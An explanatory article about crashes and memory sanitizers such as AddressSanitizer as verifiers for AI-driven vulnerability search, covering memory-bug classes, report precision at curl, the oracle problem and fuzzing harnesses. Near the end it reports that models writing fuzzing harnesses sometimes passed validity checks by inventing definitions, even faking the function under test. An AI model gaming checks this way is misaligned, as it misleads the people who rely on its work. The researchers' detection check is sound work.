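# Crashes and Sanitizers as Automatic Verifiers in AI Vulnerability Search

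## Bugs, vulnerabilities and the problem of knowing which reports are real

Vulnerability search means looking for mistakes in software that an attacker could use. Large language models, AI systems that read and write text and code, do a growing share of this work. A model reads a program's source code, guesses where it might go wrong and writes a report. For memory bugs, a large class of mistakes in which software uses the computer's memory illegally, another program can test the guess. It runs the software on an input prepared by the model and watches for a crash or an alarm from a *sanitizer*, a set of checks that the compiler builds into the software for testing. A procedure like this, which tells whether a proposed answer is right, is called a *verifier*. AI systems have found large numbers of memory bugs partly because this verifier takes little compute and is seldom wrong, whereas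 many other kinds of flaw have no verifier as good.

Without a verifier, someone who knows the code has to check which bug reports are true, and a language model can write a thousand plausible ones in an afternoon. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), by Firefox's developer Mozilla, describes this as an "asymmetric cost" because prompting a model to find a problem is cheap and easy, while answering the report is slow and expensive.

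Curl, a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, is used in most phones, cars and televisions. In *Death by a thousand slops*, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2025), wrote that worthless AI-written reports made up about 20% of the security reports submitted to the project that year. Only about 5% of the year's reports, from people and machines together, had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. At that rate, a thousand reports would include about fifty genuine ones. If each report took an hour to judge, one engineer would need twenty-five working weeks to get through them, and would spend nearly all of that time on reports that lead to no vulnerability.

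Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* that worthless reports have been practically gone since spring 2026 and that curl's difficulty now is a large volume of mostly accurate ones. The work has therefore grown. On one Thursday in May 2026, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*, May 18, 2026). The maintainers stopped taking vulnerability reports for all of July (Stenberg, 2026, *What the bliss taught us*). Maintainers now have to determine both whether a report is true and exactly what it is true of, and the second question requires some vocabulary.

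### What a program may do with memory

Operating systems, browsers and media players are written largely in C and C++. *SoK* (2018), a survey of sanitizers by Song, Lettner and colleagues, explains that these languages are efficient and give programmers full control of the hardware, but require them to make sure that every use of memory is valid. Programmers routinely make mistakes in doing this.

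To a C program, memory is a long row of numbered bytes. When the program needs room, say for a picture, it asks for a block of a certain size and receives the number (the address) of the block's first byte. A variable that holds an address is a *pointer*. The program reaches any other byte of the block by counting forward from the pointer, and when it has finished it gives the block back, so that another part of the program can have it. Ordinary C does not check the counting. Nor does it check whether the block still belongs to the code that is using the pointer. Five lines are enough to go wrong in three ways:

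```c
char *buf = malloc(8);         /* ask for 8 bytes, numbered 0 to 7    */
if (buf[0] == 'A') puts("A");  /* uninitialised read                  */
buf[8] = 'x';                  /* out-of-bounds access                */
free(buf);                     /* give the 8 bytes back               */
buf[0] = 'y';                  /* use after free                      */
```

Line 2 is an *uninitialised read*. The program owns the block but has stored nothing in it yet, so byte 0 still holds whatever was there before. A program that sends such leftover data to a stranger may leak someone's password. Line 3 is an *out-of-bounds access* because the block has eight bytes and the program writes to a ninth. Line 5 is a *use after free*. The pointer still holds the old address, but the memory there may now be in use for something else.

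Song and colleagues call a program memory safe if each pointer accesses only its "intended referent", the object the pointer was created for, and only while that object is valid. Line 3 accesses memory outside the referent, which is a spatial violation. Line 5 accesses the referent after its lifetime has ended, which is a temporal violation. They list uninitialised reads separately because the pointer is valid but the memory it points to has not been given a value.

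Programs often keep running after these mistakes, so the bugs can stay in the code for decades. Allocators commonly provide slightly more memory than the program requested, so line 3 may change a byte that nothing uses. With a different input, the byte may belong to a neighbouring object, whose value then changes silently. The program crashes only if it accesses an address that the operating system has blocked, or if it later uses the damaged data in a way that causes a crash. A sanitizer checks each access as it happens, so it catches most of the errors that would not cause a crash.

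### One flaw on its way to an attack

Imagine a small program that reads image files, each of which gives the picture's width and height, followed by its pixels. The program multiplies the width by the height, allocates a block of memory of that size, and copies in all the pixels in the file without checking that they fit. The missing check is a *bug*. The bug does no harm as long as the program opens only icons that its author drew.

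A year later someone builds the same image reader, unchanged, into a mail program that previews every incoming picture, so a stranger can now choose the file. The bug has become a *vulnerability* because it lets someone break a security rule of the software, here the rule that the sender of a picture may not alter the mail program's memory.

A *proof of concept* (PoC) is an input or procedure that demonstrates a flaw. For the image reader, it could be a file whose header gives ten by ten pixels but which contains five thousand. Anyone can open the file in a test copy of the program and observe the write past the end of the block. The file is nearly useless to an attacker, except perhaps to crash the program.

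An *exploit* uses the vulnerability to gain something, such as control of the machine. The surplus pixels would have to overwrite data that the mail program later relies on, so that the sender controls what the program does. This is usually much harder than writing a PoC, since modern systems place data at unpredictable addresses and run risky code in a *sandbox*, an isolated process with few rights. An *intrusion* is a whole attack on a system in use. For example, the sender gets the picture to a company employee, takes over the mail program, moves from that computer to others and copies the customer database.

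A real example is a flaw that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to decode video. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its history. FFmpeg numbers the pieces ("slices") of a video frame and keeps a table of which slice owns which part of the picture. In that table, 65,535 means "no owner yet", but the code, which dates from 2003, did not stop a slice from receiving that number. The bug became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers restructured the code. Since then, a frame with 65,536 slices has been enough to make the decoder mistake a non-existent neighbour for a real one and write outside its memory. Carlini and colleagues still expected an exploit to be difficult because an attacker can write only a few bytes.

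Many exploits need several vulnerabilities. An attacker who can write to any address in memory still has to know where the valuable data is, and may need a separate vulnerability that leaks addresses. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish three abilities a model may have: finding vulnerabilities, turning them into "primitives" (building blocks such as a reliable way to write to memory), and combining primitives into a complete attack. According to Mozilla, a single bug of the highest severity is usually not enough to compromise Firefox.

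### Precision and the two kinds of error

A verifier checks one thing at a time. Opening the oversized picture in a test copy shows whether the illegal write occurs, but not whether a stranger can deliver the picture or whether anyone could build an exploit from the write. That one check is still very useful. Mozilla had tried using earlier models, including GPT-4, to read high-risk code, but gave up on doing so at scale because too many of the reports were wrong. The results improved when its engineers let newer models write and run test cases, so that the system could discard suspected bugs it failed to reproduce.

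A verifier produces a *false positive* when it accepts a wrong candidate and a *false negative* when it rejects or misses a right one. For example, if the test copy of the image reader has a fault that makes it crash on every picture, every report about it passes, including the invented ones. If a flaw appears only when two parts of a program run in a particular order, and that happens once in a hundred attempts, a verifier that tries the PoC once will almost certainly reject a true report.

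*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines soundness and completeness for judgements about a program's behaviour, and both terms carry over to judgements about bug reports. If V(r) means "the verifier accepts report r" and G(r) means "report r is true", then the verifier is *sound* if V(r) ⇒ G(r), which excludes false positives, and *complete* if G(r) ⇒ V(r), which excludes false negatives. G is the "ground truth", an imaginary judge who is always right but whom nobody can consult except in trivial cases. An ideal verifier would be both sound and complete, but in general no verifier is.

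The usual measure for a batch of findings is *precision*, the share of them that are correct:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

The share of reports that are correct depends on what counts as correct. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that examines open-source software, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities with test cases to reproduce them. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be "just bugs" and three not to be bugs at all. The fix proposed in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it warned of. In May the project had received a much shorter list from a scan with Mythos Preview, with five vulnerabilities that the report called confirmed. Stenberg writes that the maintainers accepted one, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected three because curl's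 documentation already described the behaviour.

| Scan of curl | Claimed vulnerabilities | Judged vulnerabilities | Judged ordinary bugs | Judged neither | Precision for vulnerabilities | Precision for bugs of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 20% | 40% |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 | 11% | 91% |

Five findings are too few to say much about Mythos Preview. The November batch is more informative, although curl had by then raised its requirements for calling something a low-severity vulnerability, which lowers the 11% figure. That batch would be excellent for someone who wants bugs to fix, but not for someone who has to decide which of 45 reports need a security advisory.

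Precision also doesn't measure what a search missed. A scanner that reports one true bug and misses five hundred has a precision of 100%. To measure false negatives, testers need cases with known answers, which they can get, for example, by planting faults on purpose. *OASIs*, by Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, presents a tool that does this for Java programs. It makes small changes to the program and tests whether the tester's checks detect them. To look for false positives, it generates new test cases instead.

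### The oracle problem

Software testers call a verifier of program behaviour a *test oracle*, a term that goes back to work by William Howden in 1978. An oracle is easy to write for a program that squares numbers, since an input of 7 must give 49. For many programs, there is no automatic way to tell what the right output is, and this is the *oracle problem*. *Testing code when you don’t know the right answer* (Leth, 2026) describes an example. Leth, a software developer, had built a program that reads a food diary and lists the foods that may be causing the user's symptoms. Neither the user nor the developer knows the right list, so Leth invented test diaries, some with a known culprit and some in which no food was to blame. The diaries without a culprit were needed because a program that blamed every food would have found every culprit in the others.

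Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by how they deal with the oracle problem. In 317 of them, the oracle comes from a formal specification, a written statement of what the program should do. Another 245 derive it from another source, such as an earlier version of the program. Only 76 concern *implicit* oracles, which detect "obvious" faults such as a crash, and the remaining 56 deal with having no automatic oracle. Most industrial software has no formal specification, so a person often has to judge the results, and every additional test takes more of that person's time.

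AI vulnerability search has mostly relied on implicit oracles, which were the smallest of the three families of automatic oracle in that literature. Implicit oracles need no specification because they use rules that hold for every program. For example, an image reader, a browser and a bank's payment system should never read outside a buffer (a block of memory set aside for data). One tool can enforce this rule on thousands of programs without any information about what each program is for.

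"Only the owner may delete the file" is a different sort of rule because it is specific to one program. In a shared folder any member may delete a file, and in an archive perhaps nobody may. The processor performs the same kind of legal operations whether the owner or a stranger deletes the file. Recognizing the error therefore requires knowing the program's own rule, which often nobody has written down. Three of the five Mythos findings in curl failed for this sort of reason, because the apparent flaw was behaviour that curl's documentation allowed for.

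Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory bugs partly because AddressSanitizer, the most widely used sanitizer, separates real bugs from invented ones, and all 112 bugs they had sent to Mozilla using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, proved to be real. They had no such near-perfect check for *logic flaws*, in which a program breaks one of its own rules while every low-level operation is legal.

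The share of a program's vulnerabilities that fall under the universal rules varies. Curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, and Stenberg attributes 14 of them to mistakes that a memory-safe language, which rules out most illegal accesses by design, would most likely have prevented. This share is probably not typical of C code, because curl's maintainers have used *fuzzing* for years. Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for failures, and it removes memory bugs first.

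## How a sanitizer turns an illegal memory access into a yes-or-no answer

The simplest implicit oracle is a crash. An operating system gives a program memory in *pages*, usually of 4,096 bytes, and keeps a table of the pages the program may use. The processor checks this table whenever the program reads or writes memory. If the address is on a page not in the table, the processor halts the instruction, and the operating system normally ends the program with an error signal called a *segmentation fault*. A testing script can detect that signal without human help.

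Some bugs always cause this kind of failure. Carlini and colleagues describe one that Mythos Preview found in the network code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An unusual packet causes the system to write through a null pointer, which holds the address 0. The page at that address is normally inaccessible, so the write crashes the whole machine.

Most overflows cause no such fault, because a page is far larger than most objects. In the five-line C program above, the ninth byte of the eight-byte block almost always lies on the same page as the first eight. Each entry in the table covers a whole page, so the access succeeds.

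Vintila, Zieris and Horsch (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Memory Safety Sanitizers*, generated 232 small C programs, each with one planted memory error, and first ran them without a sanitizer. In 42 programs, the memory layout put the target out of reach, so the error could not occur. Another 24 ended in a segmentation fault. The remaining 166 made the illegal access and finished with no sign of an error. A verifier that checked only for crashes would have missed 166 of 190 errors, or 87%.

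The share is probably lower in real software, where damaged data often causes a crash later. But a late crash can happen in code that has no bug, which makes the cause hard to find. In the lecture slides *Automated Test-Case Generation*, Gurfinkel (2020) lists "do not crash" as an oracle that is easy to check but often uninformative or too slow to react.

One way to make crashes more likely is to give every block of memory its own page, next to a page the program isn't allowed to access. This takes a lot of memory. Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues tried such a tool on 18 benchmark programs in *AddressSanitizer*, the 2012 Google paper that introduced ASan, and 12 of the programs ran out of memory. Such tools also miss small overflows. A block has to start at a round address, so a five-byte block can't end exactly at the page boundary, and a read just past its end may land in unused filler.

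### A map with one byte for every eight

ASan instead keeps its own map of memory, accurate to the byte, and checks the map before each access. The compiler inserts these checks when it builds the program, and a library that runs with the program keeps the map up to date. The library can do this because it replaces `malloc` and `free`, the functions a C program uses to obtain and return memory.

The map is called *shadow memory*, and one byte of it describes eight bytes of the program's memory. This works because `malloc` typically returns addresses divisible by eight. If memory is divided into groups of eight bytes, every block starts at the beginning of a group, and only its last group can be partly filled. In any group, then, the usable bytes come first and the forbidden ones after them. That leaves nine possible states, which fit easily into one byte:

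- 0 means that the program may use all eight bytes.
- A number *k* from 1 to 7 means that it may use only the first *k*.
- A negative number means that it may use none of them. Different negative numbers record different reasons, such as "gap between blocks" or "freed memory".

To find the shadow byte for an address, ASan computes

shadow address = (address >> 3) + offset

The operation `>> 3` drops the last three binary digits, which divides the address by eight and ignores the remainder. Addresses 8,000 to 8,007 all give 1,000, so they share a shadow byte. The offset is constant for each type of system and places the map in a range of addresses the program doesn't otherwise use.

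Before a read or write of 1, 2 or 4 bytes, the compiler inserts the equivalent of this:

```c
k = *(signed char *)((addr >> 3) + OFFSET);   /* fetch the shadow byte */
if (k != 0 && (addr & 7) + size > k)
    report_and_stop(addr);
```

The expression `addr & 7` gives the position of the address within its eight-byte group, from 0 to 7. Adding the size of the access gives the number of bytes from the start of the group that must be usable. If that number is greater than a nonzero *k*, the access is illegal. An eight-byte access needs the whole group, so it is illegal whenever *k* is not 0. For most accesses in a healthy program, *k* is 0 and the access goes ahead after one extra memory read and a comparison.

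The checks would catch few overflows if valid objects lay side by side, because an overflow from one would land in the next. ASan's `malloc` therefore leaves a forbidden gap, called a *redzone*, on each side of every block, and the compiler puts redzones around local and global variables. Memory that the map marks as forbidden is called *poisoned*. In the 2012 version, the redzones between blocks were 128 bytes by default, with a minimum of 32.

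An ordinary `malloc` might reuse freed memory immediately, so an old pointer would lead to valid memory again. ASan's `free` instead poisons the entire block and puts it at the end of a queue called the *quarantine*, which held 256 megabytes by default in 2012. Any access to the block through the old pointer hits poisoned bytes until the block leaves the queue.

### Thirteen bytes, worked through

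Suppose a program asks for 13 bytes and receives a block that starts at address 8,000. The first eight bytes fill a group, so their shadow byte, at offset + 1,000, is 0. The other five begin the next group, so its shadow byte, at offset + 1,001, is 5. The shadow byte at offset + 1,002 covers the redzone and is negative.

Now the program reads the byte at offset 12, the last one it owns. The address is 8,012, which leads to shadow byte 1,001, so *k* is 5. The position within the group is 4, because 8,012 is 4 more than 8,008. The sum 4 + 1 is 5, which is not greater than 5, and the read passes. At offset 13 the position is 5, the sum is 6, and ASan stops the program. The same arithmetic covers other accesses to the block:

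| Access | *k* | Position + size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 byte at offset 5 | 0 | not needed | pass |
| 1 byte at offset 12 | 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 | pass |
| 1 byte at offset 13 | 5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | report |
| 4 bytes at offset 12 | 5 | 4 + 4 = 8 | report |
| 1 byte at offset 16 | negative | 0 + 1 = 1 | report |

The four-byte read starts on a legal byte and still fails, as it should, because three of its bytes lie outside the block.

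Serebryany and colleagues found that ASan slowed a standard set of benchmark programs by 73% on average, with the worst-affected program taking 2.67 times as long. Memory use rose to 3.37 times the original overall, and to more than 24 times for one program. They used the smallest redzones and no quarantine, so the overhead is higher in normal use. LLVM, the compiler project that maintains the tool, gives a typical slowdown of two times in its current documentation, *AddressSanitizer*. Valgrind, an older checker that works on compiled programs, slowed the same benchmarks about twentyfold, although it also finds uninitialised reads, which ASan does not. Google began testing its Chromium browser with ASan in May 2011, and in ten months found over 300 previously unknown bugs, about 210 of them uses of freed memory.

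### Reading a report

If the program reads offset 13, ASan prints a report. Shortened, and with invented file names, it would look like this:

```
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: heap-buffer-overflow on address 0x50200000001d
READ of size 1 at 0x50200000001d thread T0
    #0 last_letter  title.c:9
    #1 main         title.c:21
0x50200000001d is located 0 bytes after 13-byte region
               [0x502000000010,0x50200000001d)
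allocated by thread T0 here:
    #0 malloc
    #1 main         title.c:18
Shadow bytes around the buggy address:
  fa fa 00[05]fa fa
```

The first line gives the type of error and the address, in base 16. The *heap* is the part of memory from which `malloc` takes its blocks. On the second line, `READ of size 1` means the program was reading one byte; a `WRITE` would usually worry a security engineer more. `T0` is the program's main thread. A thread is a sequence of instructions, and a program can run several at once.

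The numbered lines show that the program made the access at line 9 of `title.c`, in the function `last_letter`, which it had called from line 21 of the same file. The next part gives the address as 0 bytes after a 13-byte region, the nearest block, so the program went exactly one byte too far. A second list shows that the program allocated the block at line 18. For a use after free, a third list would show where the program freed the block.

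The shadow map is at the bottom. `fa` marks a redzone next to a heap block, `00` and `05` are the two shadow bytes from the example, and the brackets mark the one that failed the check. Freed memory would show as `fd`.

A programmer needs these details to repair the bug, but verification requires only a yes-or-no answer. ASan ends the program at the first error with a nonzero exit code, which usually signals failure, and a script can check the exit code and look for the report's first line. According to LLVM's documentation, ASan stops at the first error because a memory error leaves the program in an inconsistent state, and later reports could be misleading.

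*Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this yes-or-no answer. A language model writes an input that should trigger a suspected bug, and the system runs it on a copy of the software built with a sanitizer. If there is no crash, the model also receives a list of the code that ran, because a "no" alone doesn't help it correct the input. In one case, the bug was in code that handles programs for one family of chips, and the list showed that the model's inputs had been reaching the code for a different family. The model changed the value that selects the chip, and the next input triggered the bug.

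### The other sanitizers

Other kinds of mistake need a different map or a different check. MemorySanitizer (MSan) tracks which bits of memory the program has given a value. It lets a program copy uninitialised memory, which is often harmless, and raises an alarm only when the program uses the value, for example to decide which branch to take (Stepanov and Serebryany, *MemorySanitizer*). UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) checks for operations whose result C does not define, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store. ThreadSanitizer looks for *data races*, in which two threads access the same memory without coordination and at least one of them writes. ASan also has versions for the kernel, the core of an operating system. *AddressSanitizer/ThreadSanitizer for Linux Kernel and userspace* (Serebryany and Vyukov, 2013) presented early ideas for the Linux version, which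 became KASAN. *Kernel Address Sanitizer*, from the documentation of Google's Fuchsia operating system, describes a similar tool that uses the same shadow map and redzones but halts the whole kernel on an illegal access.

A tester can't simply turn on all of these sanitizers at once. ASan and MSan use incompatible memory maps, so each needs its own build of the program and its own test runs. ASan and UBSan work together, but an early alarm from one ends the run before the other can catch a worse error. *CombiSan*, by Marini, Gorter and colleagues, combines the three into one tool that collects all the errors from a run before acting on them. They tried it on ten programs that OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, tests daily without MSan. It found 81 new bugs, including 38 uses of uninitialised memory and 17 illegal accesses of the kind that ASan detects. Because of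 those 17, part of the gain must have come from something other than adding MSan's checks, perhaps from more or different fuzzing.

### How close to perfect

Carlini and colleagues call ASan a "perfect crash oracle" and report no false positives in their work on FFmpeg. This is a claim about soundness, as defined earlier, meaning that the errors ASan reports are real memory errors. It does not cover completeness, where ASan is far from perfect.

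The evidence for soundness is good. Vintila and colleagues ran ASan on a corrected version of each of their test programs and got no false alarms, though the programs were very simple. In *UBFUZZ*, Li and Su (2024) searched five years of the bug trackers for GCC and LLVM, the two main C compilers, and found only 29 reports of wrong answers from sanitizers. About two thirds of these, or roughly 19 for the whole family of sanitizers, concerned false alarms. Users have every reason to report false alarms, since they send them looking for bugs that don't exist.

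Serebryany and colleagues found and fixed a few such cases. One arose because the compiler merges small reads. If a program reads the first and third bytes of a three-byte object, the compiler may replace the two reads with a single, faster four-byte read and ignore the extra bytes. The program was correct, but ASan detected a read past the end of the object. The engineers partly disabled this merging in programs built with ASan.

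ASan can still raise false alarms when only part of a program is built with it. Trail of Bits' *Understanding AddressSanitizer* (2024), a guide by a security company whose engineers have contributed code to ASan, explains how this happens with a C++ *vector*, a list that reserves spare room so that it can grow. ASan poisons the spare room. When checked code adds an element, it also clears the poison from the space the element fills. A library built without ASan adds the element but leaves the space marked as poisoned, so ASan stops the program the next time checked code reads that valid element. LLVM's documentation describes this check as prone to false positives and explains how to turn it off. The better solution is to build everything with ASan, which is also the only way to catch illegal accesses inside the library.

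MSan depends even more on complete builds. If a library compiled without MSan's checks writes a value to memory, MSan still treats that memory as uninitialised, so OSS-Fuzz leaves MSan off by default. Marini and colleagues found that 40% of projects on the service had chosen to use it, compared with 77% for ASan. UBSan's reports can be correct but still unwanted. In one project that Marini and colleagues examined, the developers deliberately ignored certain integer overflows because similar software does the same. The near-perfect record therefore applies to ASan in a complete build, not to sanitizers in general, and it doesn't measure whether a true report matters for security.

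The planted errors of Vintila and colleagues give an estimate of ASan's completeness. They counted an error as caught if the program could not carry it out, whatever the reason, so a fair reading has to compare ASan with the same programs built without it:

| Planted error | Caught without a sanitizer | Caught with ASan |
|---|---|---|
| Running over the edge of an object | 40% | 78% |
| Jumping to a wrong position, as with a bad index | 25% | 25% |
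| Treating an object as a larger type | 40% | 60% |
| Using memory after its lifetime | 0% | 50% |
| Freeing a block twice | 0% | 100% |
| Freeing an address that `malloc` never returned | 0% | 100% |

These percentages depend on how many variants of each error the tool generated, not on how often programmers make that error, so they don't measure the share of real bugs that ASan finds. They do show where ASan has gaps, which follow from its design. ASan checks whether the memory at an address is valid at the time of the access, but not whether the pointer is supposed to point there.

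An overflow inside one object is the clearest example of an error that ASan misses. Song and colleagues describe a record with seven bytes for a user's name followed by one byte that marks the user as an administrator. A program that copies eight bytes into the name overwrites the mark, and an ordinary user may become an administrator. The record is eight bytes long, so its shadow byte is 0 and the check passes. ASan can't put a redzone between the two fields because other code relies on their exact positions.

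A bad index can also jump over a redzone. If a program has a block of 100 bytes and writes to position 500, the write may land inside another block, which the map marks as valid memory. This is why ASan adds nothing in the second row of the table. Larger redzones help against short jumps but use more memory.

The quarantine has a limit of the same kind. In an example from the 2012 paper, a program frees a one-megabyte block, then allocates and frees a 256-megabyte block. The large block pushes the small one out of the quarantine. A new allocation may then reuse the small block's addresses, and if it does, a stale pointer to them passes every check. Vintila and colleagues forced this kind of reuse in half of their tests for use after lifetime, and ASan missed all of those. *Tech-ASan* (2025), a paper on a faster variant, plays the problem down because few people have reported such misses in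 practice. The lack of reports is weak evidence, since a miss leaves no trace to report.

Many large programs also use a *custom allocator*, which requests one big block of memory and cuts pieces from it as needed. ASan treats the block as a single object whose shadow bytes are all 0, so it misses an overflow from one piece into the next unless the programmers add calls that poison the gaps. Trail of Bits found a related case during an audit. Its engineers read the code and found a comparison of two lists that ran past the end of the shorter one. They had been fuzzing the same code with ASan without any alarm, because the container held spare room that ASan did not yet poison. They later added the missing poisoning for that type of container to LLVM.

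A smaller gap arises because the sanitizer checks only one shadow byte per access. A four-byte write that starts at position 6 of an eight-byte block touches positions 6 to 9. The shadow byte for the block is 0, so the write passes, although half of it falls outside the block. Serebryany and colleagues accepted this gap because every solution they considered would have slowed down the common case.

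Sanitizers also have bugs. Li and Su took valid programs, planted errors in them and compiled each program in several ways. When one build raised an alarm and another did not, they used a debugger to check whether the second had also executed the faulty line. If it had, the sanitizer had probably missed the error. If it hadn't, the compiler had removed the line during optimisation, so there was no error left to catch. In five months they found 31 bugs that made GCC's and LLVM's sanitizers miss errors. In one of them, GCC's ASan caught an overflow in an unoptimised build but missed it in an optimised one, so a tester who gets no alarm from one build may still get one from another.

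Other sanitizers close some of these gaps by storing the bounds of the intended object with each pointer, so they report an access that lands in a neighbouring object even though that memory is valid. One of them, EffectiveSan, caught all the bad-index errors in tests by Vintila and colleagues, including those inside a single object, but only 6% of the uses of objects after their lifetime had ended. Song and colleagues add that tools of this type are slower, raise more false alarms and generally can't be mixed with unchecked code. A tool that misses errors but rarely flags correct code is better for someone who has to sort thousands of machine-written bug reports.

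ASan also requires the source code, or at least control over how the program is built. *MallocSan* (2026) points out that ASan therefore can't be used on closed-source applications. Checkers such as Valgrind work on compiled programs, but they slow them down much more than ASan does and detect few of the errors in local and global variables.

Even a flawless sanitizer checks only the memory accesses that a program makes. The image reader described earlier could open a million well-formed pictures under ASan without raising an alarm, because none contains more pixels than its header specifies. Song and colleagues observe that hand-written tests tend to use valid inputs, while attackers send invalid ones. Years of fuzzing missed the FFmpeg flaw, presumably because no fuzzer had produced a frame with 65,536 slices. The *harness*, the small program that feeds inputs to the code under test, determines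 which parts of the program those inputs can reach.

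## The harness, which makes a piece of software searchable

A command-line program that converts images can open a test file by itself. A library can't, because it is a collection of functions that do nothing until another program calls them. To test a library, someone has to write that other program. For the image reader described earlier, the harness could be this short:

```
function test_one_input(bytes):
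    image = read_image(bytes)      # pass the bytes to the library
    if image exists:
        free_image(image)          # give the memory back
    return
```

A fuzzer calls this function repeatedly with different bytes, usually within a single process. The manual for LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a common fuzzer, requires the harness to tolerate any input, including an empty or huge one, and never to end the process itself. The harness should also be fast, do the same thing every time it receives the same bytes, and avoid changing global variables, since a change could affect the next run. The manual recommends narrow harnesses, so a library that reads several file formats should have one for each.

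### Coverage as partial credit

Random bytes almost never form a valid picture, so most fuzzers build on inputs that have already got somewhere. The compiler adds counters that record which parts of the code a run executes (its *coverage*), and the fuzzer keeps a collection of useful inputs, the *corpus*. It then repeats five steps:

1. Choose an input from the corpus.
2. Change it at random, for example by flipping a bit, inserting a byte or joining it to part of another input.
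3. Run the harness on the result.
4. If the run reached code that no earlier input had reached, add the new input to the corpus.
5. If the run crashed or a sanitizer raised an alarm, save the input as a PoC.

Step 4 is needed because crashes alone don't show which other inputs are close to causing one. LLVM's manual has a toy function that crashes only on the input "HI!" and compares the letters one after another. A fuzzer that recorded only crashes would treat "HIX" and "QQQ" the same, and a random three-byte guess would succeed once in 256³, or about 16.8 million, attempts. But an input that starts with "H" makes the program run one more comparison. Coverage records this, so the fuzzer keeps the input and then has to find only the next letter. If every change hit the right byte, each letter would take about 256 guesses and all three about 768. For *n* letters, the search would take roughly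 256 × *n* attempts instead of 256ⁿ. A real fuzzer wastes many changes on the wrong bytes, though libFuzzer also uses the values the program compares to help its search. In the manual's sample run, the last progress line before the crash is for attempt 1,832.

Fuzzers guided by coverage favor inputs that run new code, but a bug may need an unusual value in code that has already run. This probably explains why fuzzers missed the FFmpeg flaw. A video frame with 60,000 slices runs much the same code as one with 600, so coverage doesn't show a fuzzer that it is getting closer to 65,536. Fuzzers also have trouble with checksums, such as the number in each block of a PNG image that is computed from the block's contents. Almost any random change makes that number wrong, so the program rejects the file early. LLVM suggests compiling a separate version of the software for fuzzing, with such checks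 turned off.

### A public stock of harnesses

OSS-Fuzz has found tens of thousands of bugs since Google launched it in 2016, according to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026). *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the total above 50,000. To join, a project needs a build script and at least one harness. Projects often add some starting inputs and a dictionary of keywords from their file format. Google then does the fuzzing for free.

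The service was designed for fuzzers, but it also produced a large set of programs that anyone can build with a sanitizer and test in the same way. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand of these repositories, which have roughly 7,000 entry points in total. Without the existing harnesses, someone would have had to prepare each entry point first.

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest in which automated systems searched for bugs and repaired them, used harnesses in the same format. The organiser was DARPA, the US defence research agency. Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, write the task as finding a harness *h*, a sanitizer *san* and an input *I* such that

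Trigger(*h*, *san*, *I*, *S*) = True

for the software *S*. An input therefore proved nothing by itself; it counted only together with a particular harness and sanitizer. Dropbear, a program for logging in to remote computers, came with 17 harnesses. With three sanitizers each, that made 51 separate test programs, and the team's system distributed such programs over about 100 machines. One of its strategies wrote a new harness for code that had none.

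### Inputs composed by reading the code

A language model can read the code that rejects an input, which a fuzzer can't do. Team Atlanta's *MLLA* describes part of the system that won AIxCC. One of the contest's targets was Apache Tika, which had just added a parser for a 3D-model format. A file in this format is a ZIP archive containing a manifest that names another XML file in the archive. Random changes to such a file nearly always break the archive's structure or its checksums. Team Atlanta's models instead write short Python programs that build valid archives with correct checksums and vary only the contents. An ordinary fuzzer then uses these archives as starting inputs. The method helped find at least seven vulnerabilities in the contest. The team had turned off its own logs to save money, so this minimum comes from the organisers' records.

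Models can use coverage as well. The system that Desai and colleagues built gave the model a list of the code that had run. DrillAgent, presented in *Execution-State-Aware LLM Reasoning for Automated Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation* (Li, Che and colleagues, 2026), goes further by finding the conditions in the source code that stopped an attempt and describing them to the model in words. One test case was a known flaw in the multimedia program GPAC that can be triggered only by a well-formed MP4 file of an uncommon kind. DrillAgent first managed to produce such files, then triggered the crash in its third round of refinement. A general-purpose agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed after 74 attempts, switching between broken files and valid ones that never reached the flaw. On a benchmark of known C and C++ vulnerabilities, DrillAgent solved up to 52.8% more tasks than the best earlier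 agent.

### Harnesses written by models

Google began using models to write harnesses in 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities* reports that by late 2024 the work had uncovered 26 vulnerabilities, including a flaw about twenty years old in the encryption library OpenSSL.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation*, tested an improved method on 243 functions, each from a different project. Within three attempts it produced a working harness for 87% of the C functions and 81% of the C++ functions. A working harness had to, among other things, compile, call the function, run for a minute without a crash and increase coverage. Models sometimes pass such tests by inventing definitions, which appeared in more than 10 of 56 harnesses in an earlier part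 of the study. One model didn't have the library's function for preparing a buffer, so it made up its own. A harness can even define a fake version of the function it is supposed to test. Yang and colleagues added a check that parses each harness and looks for such fabrications.

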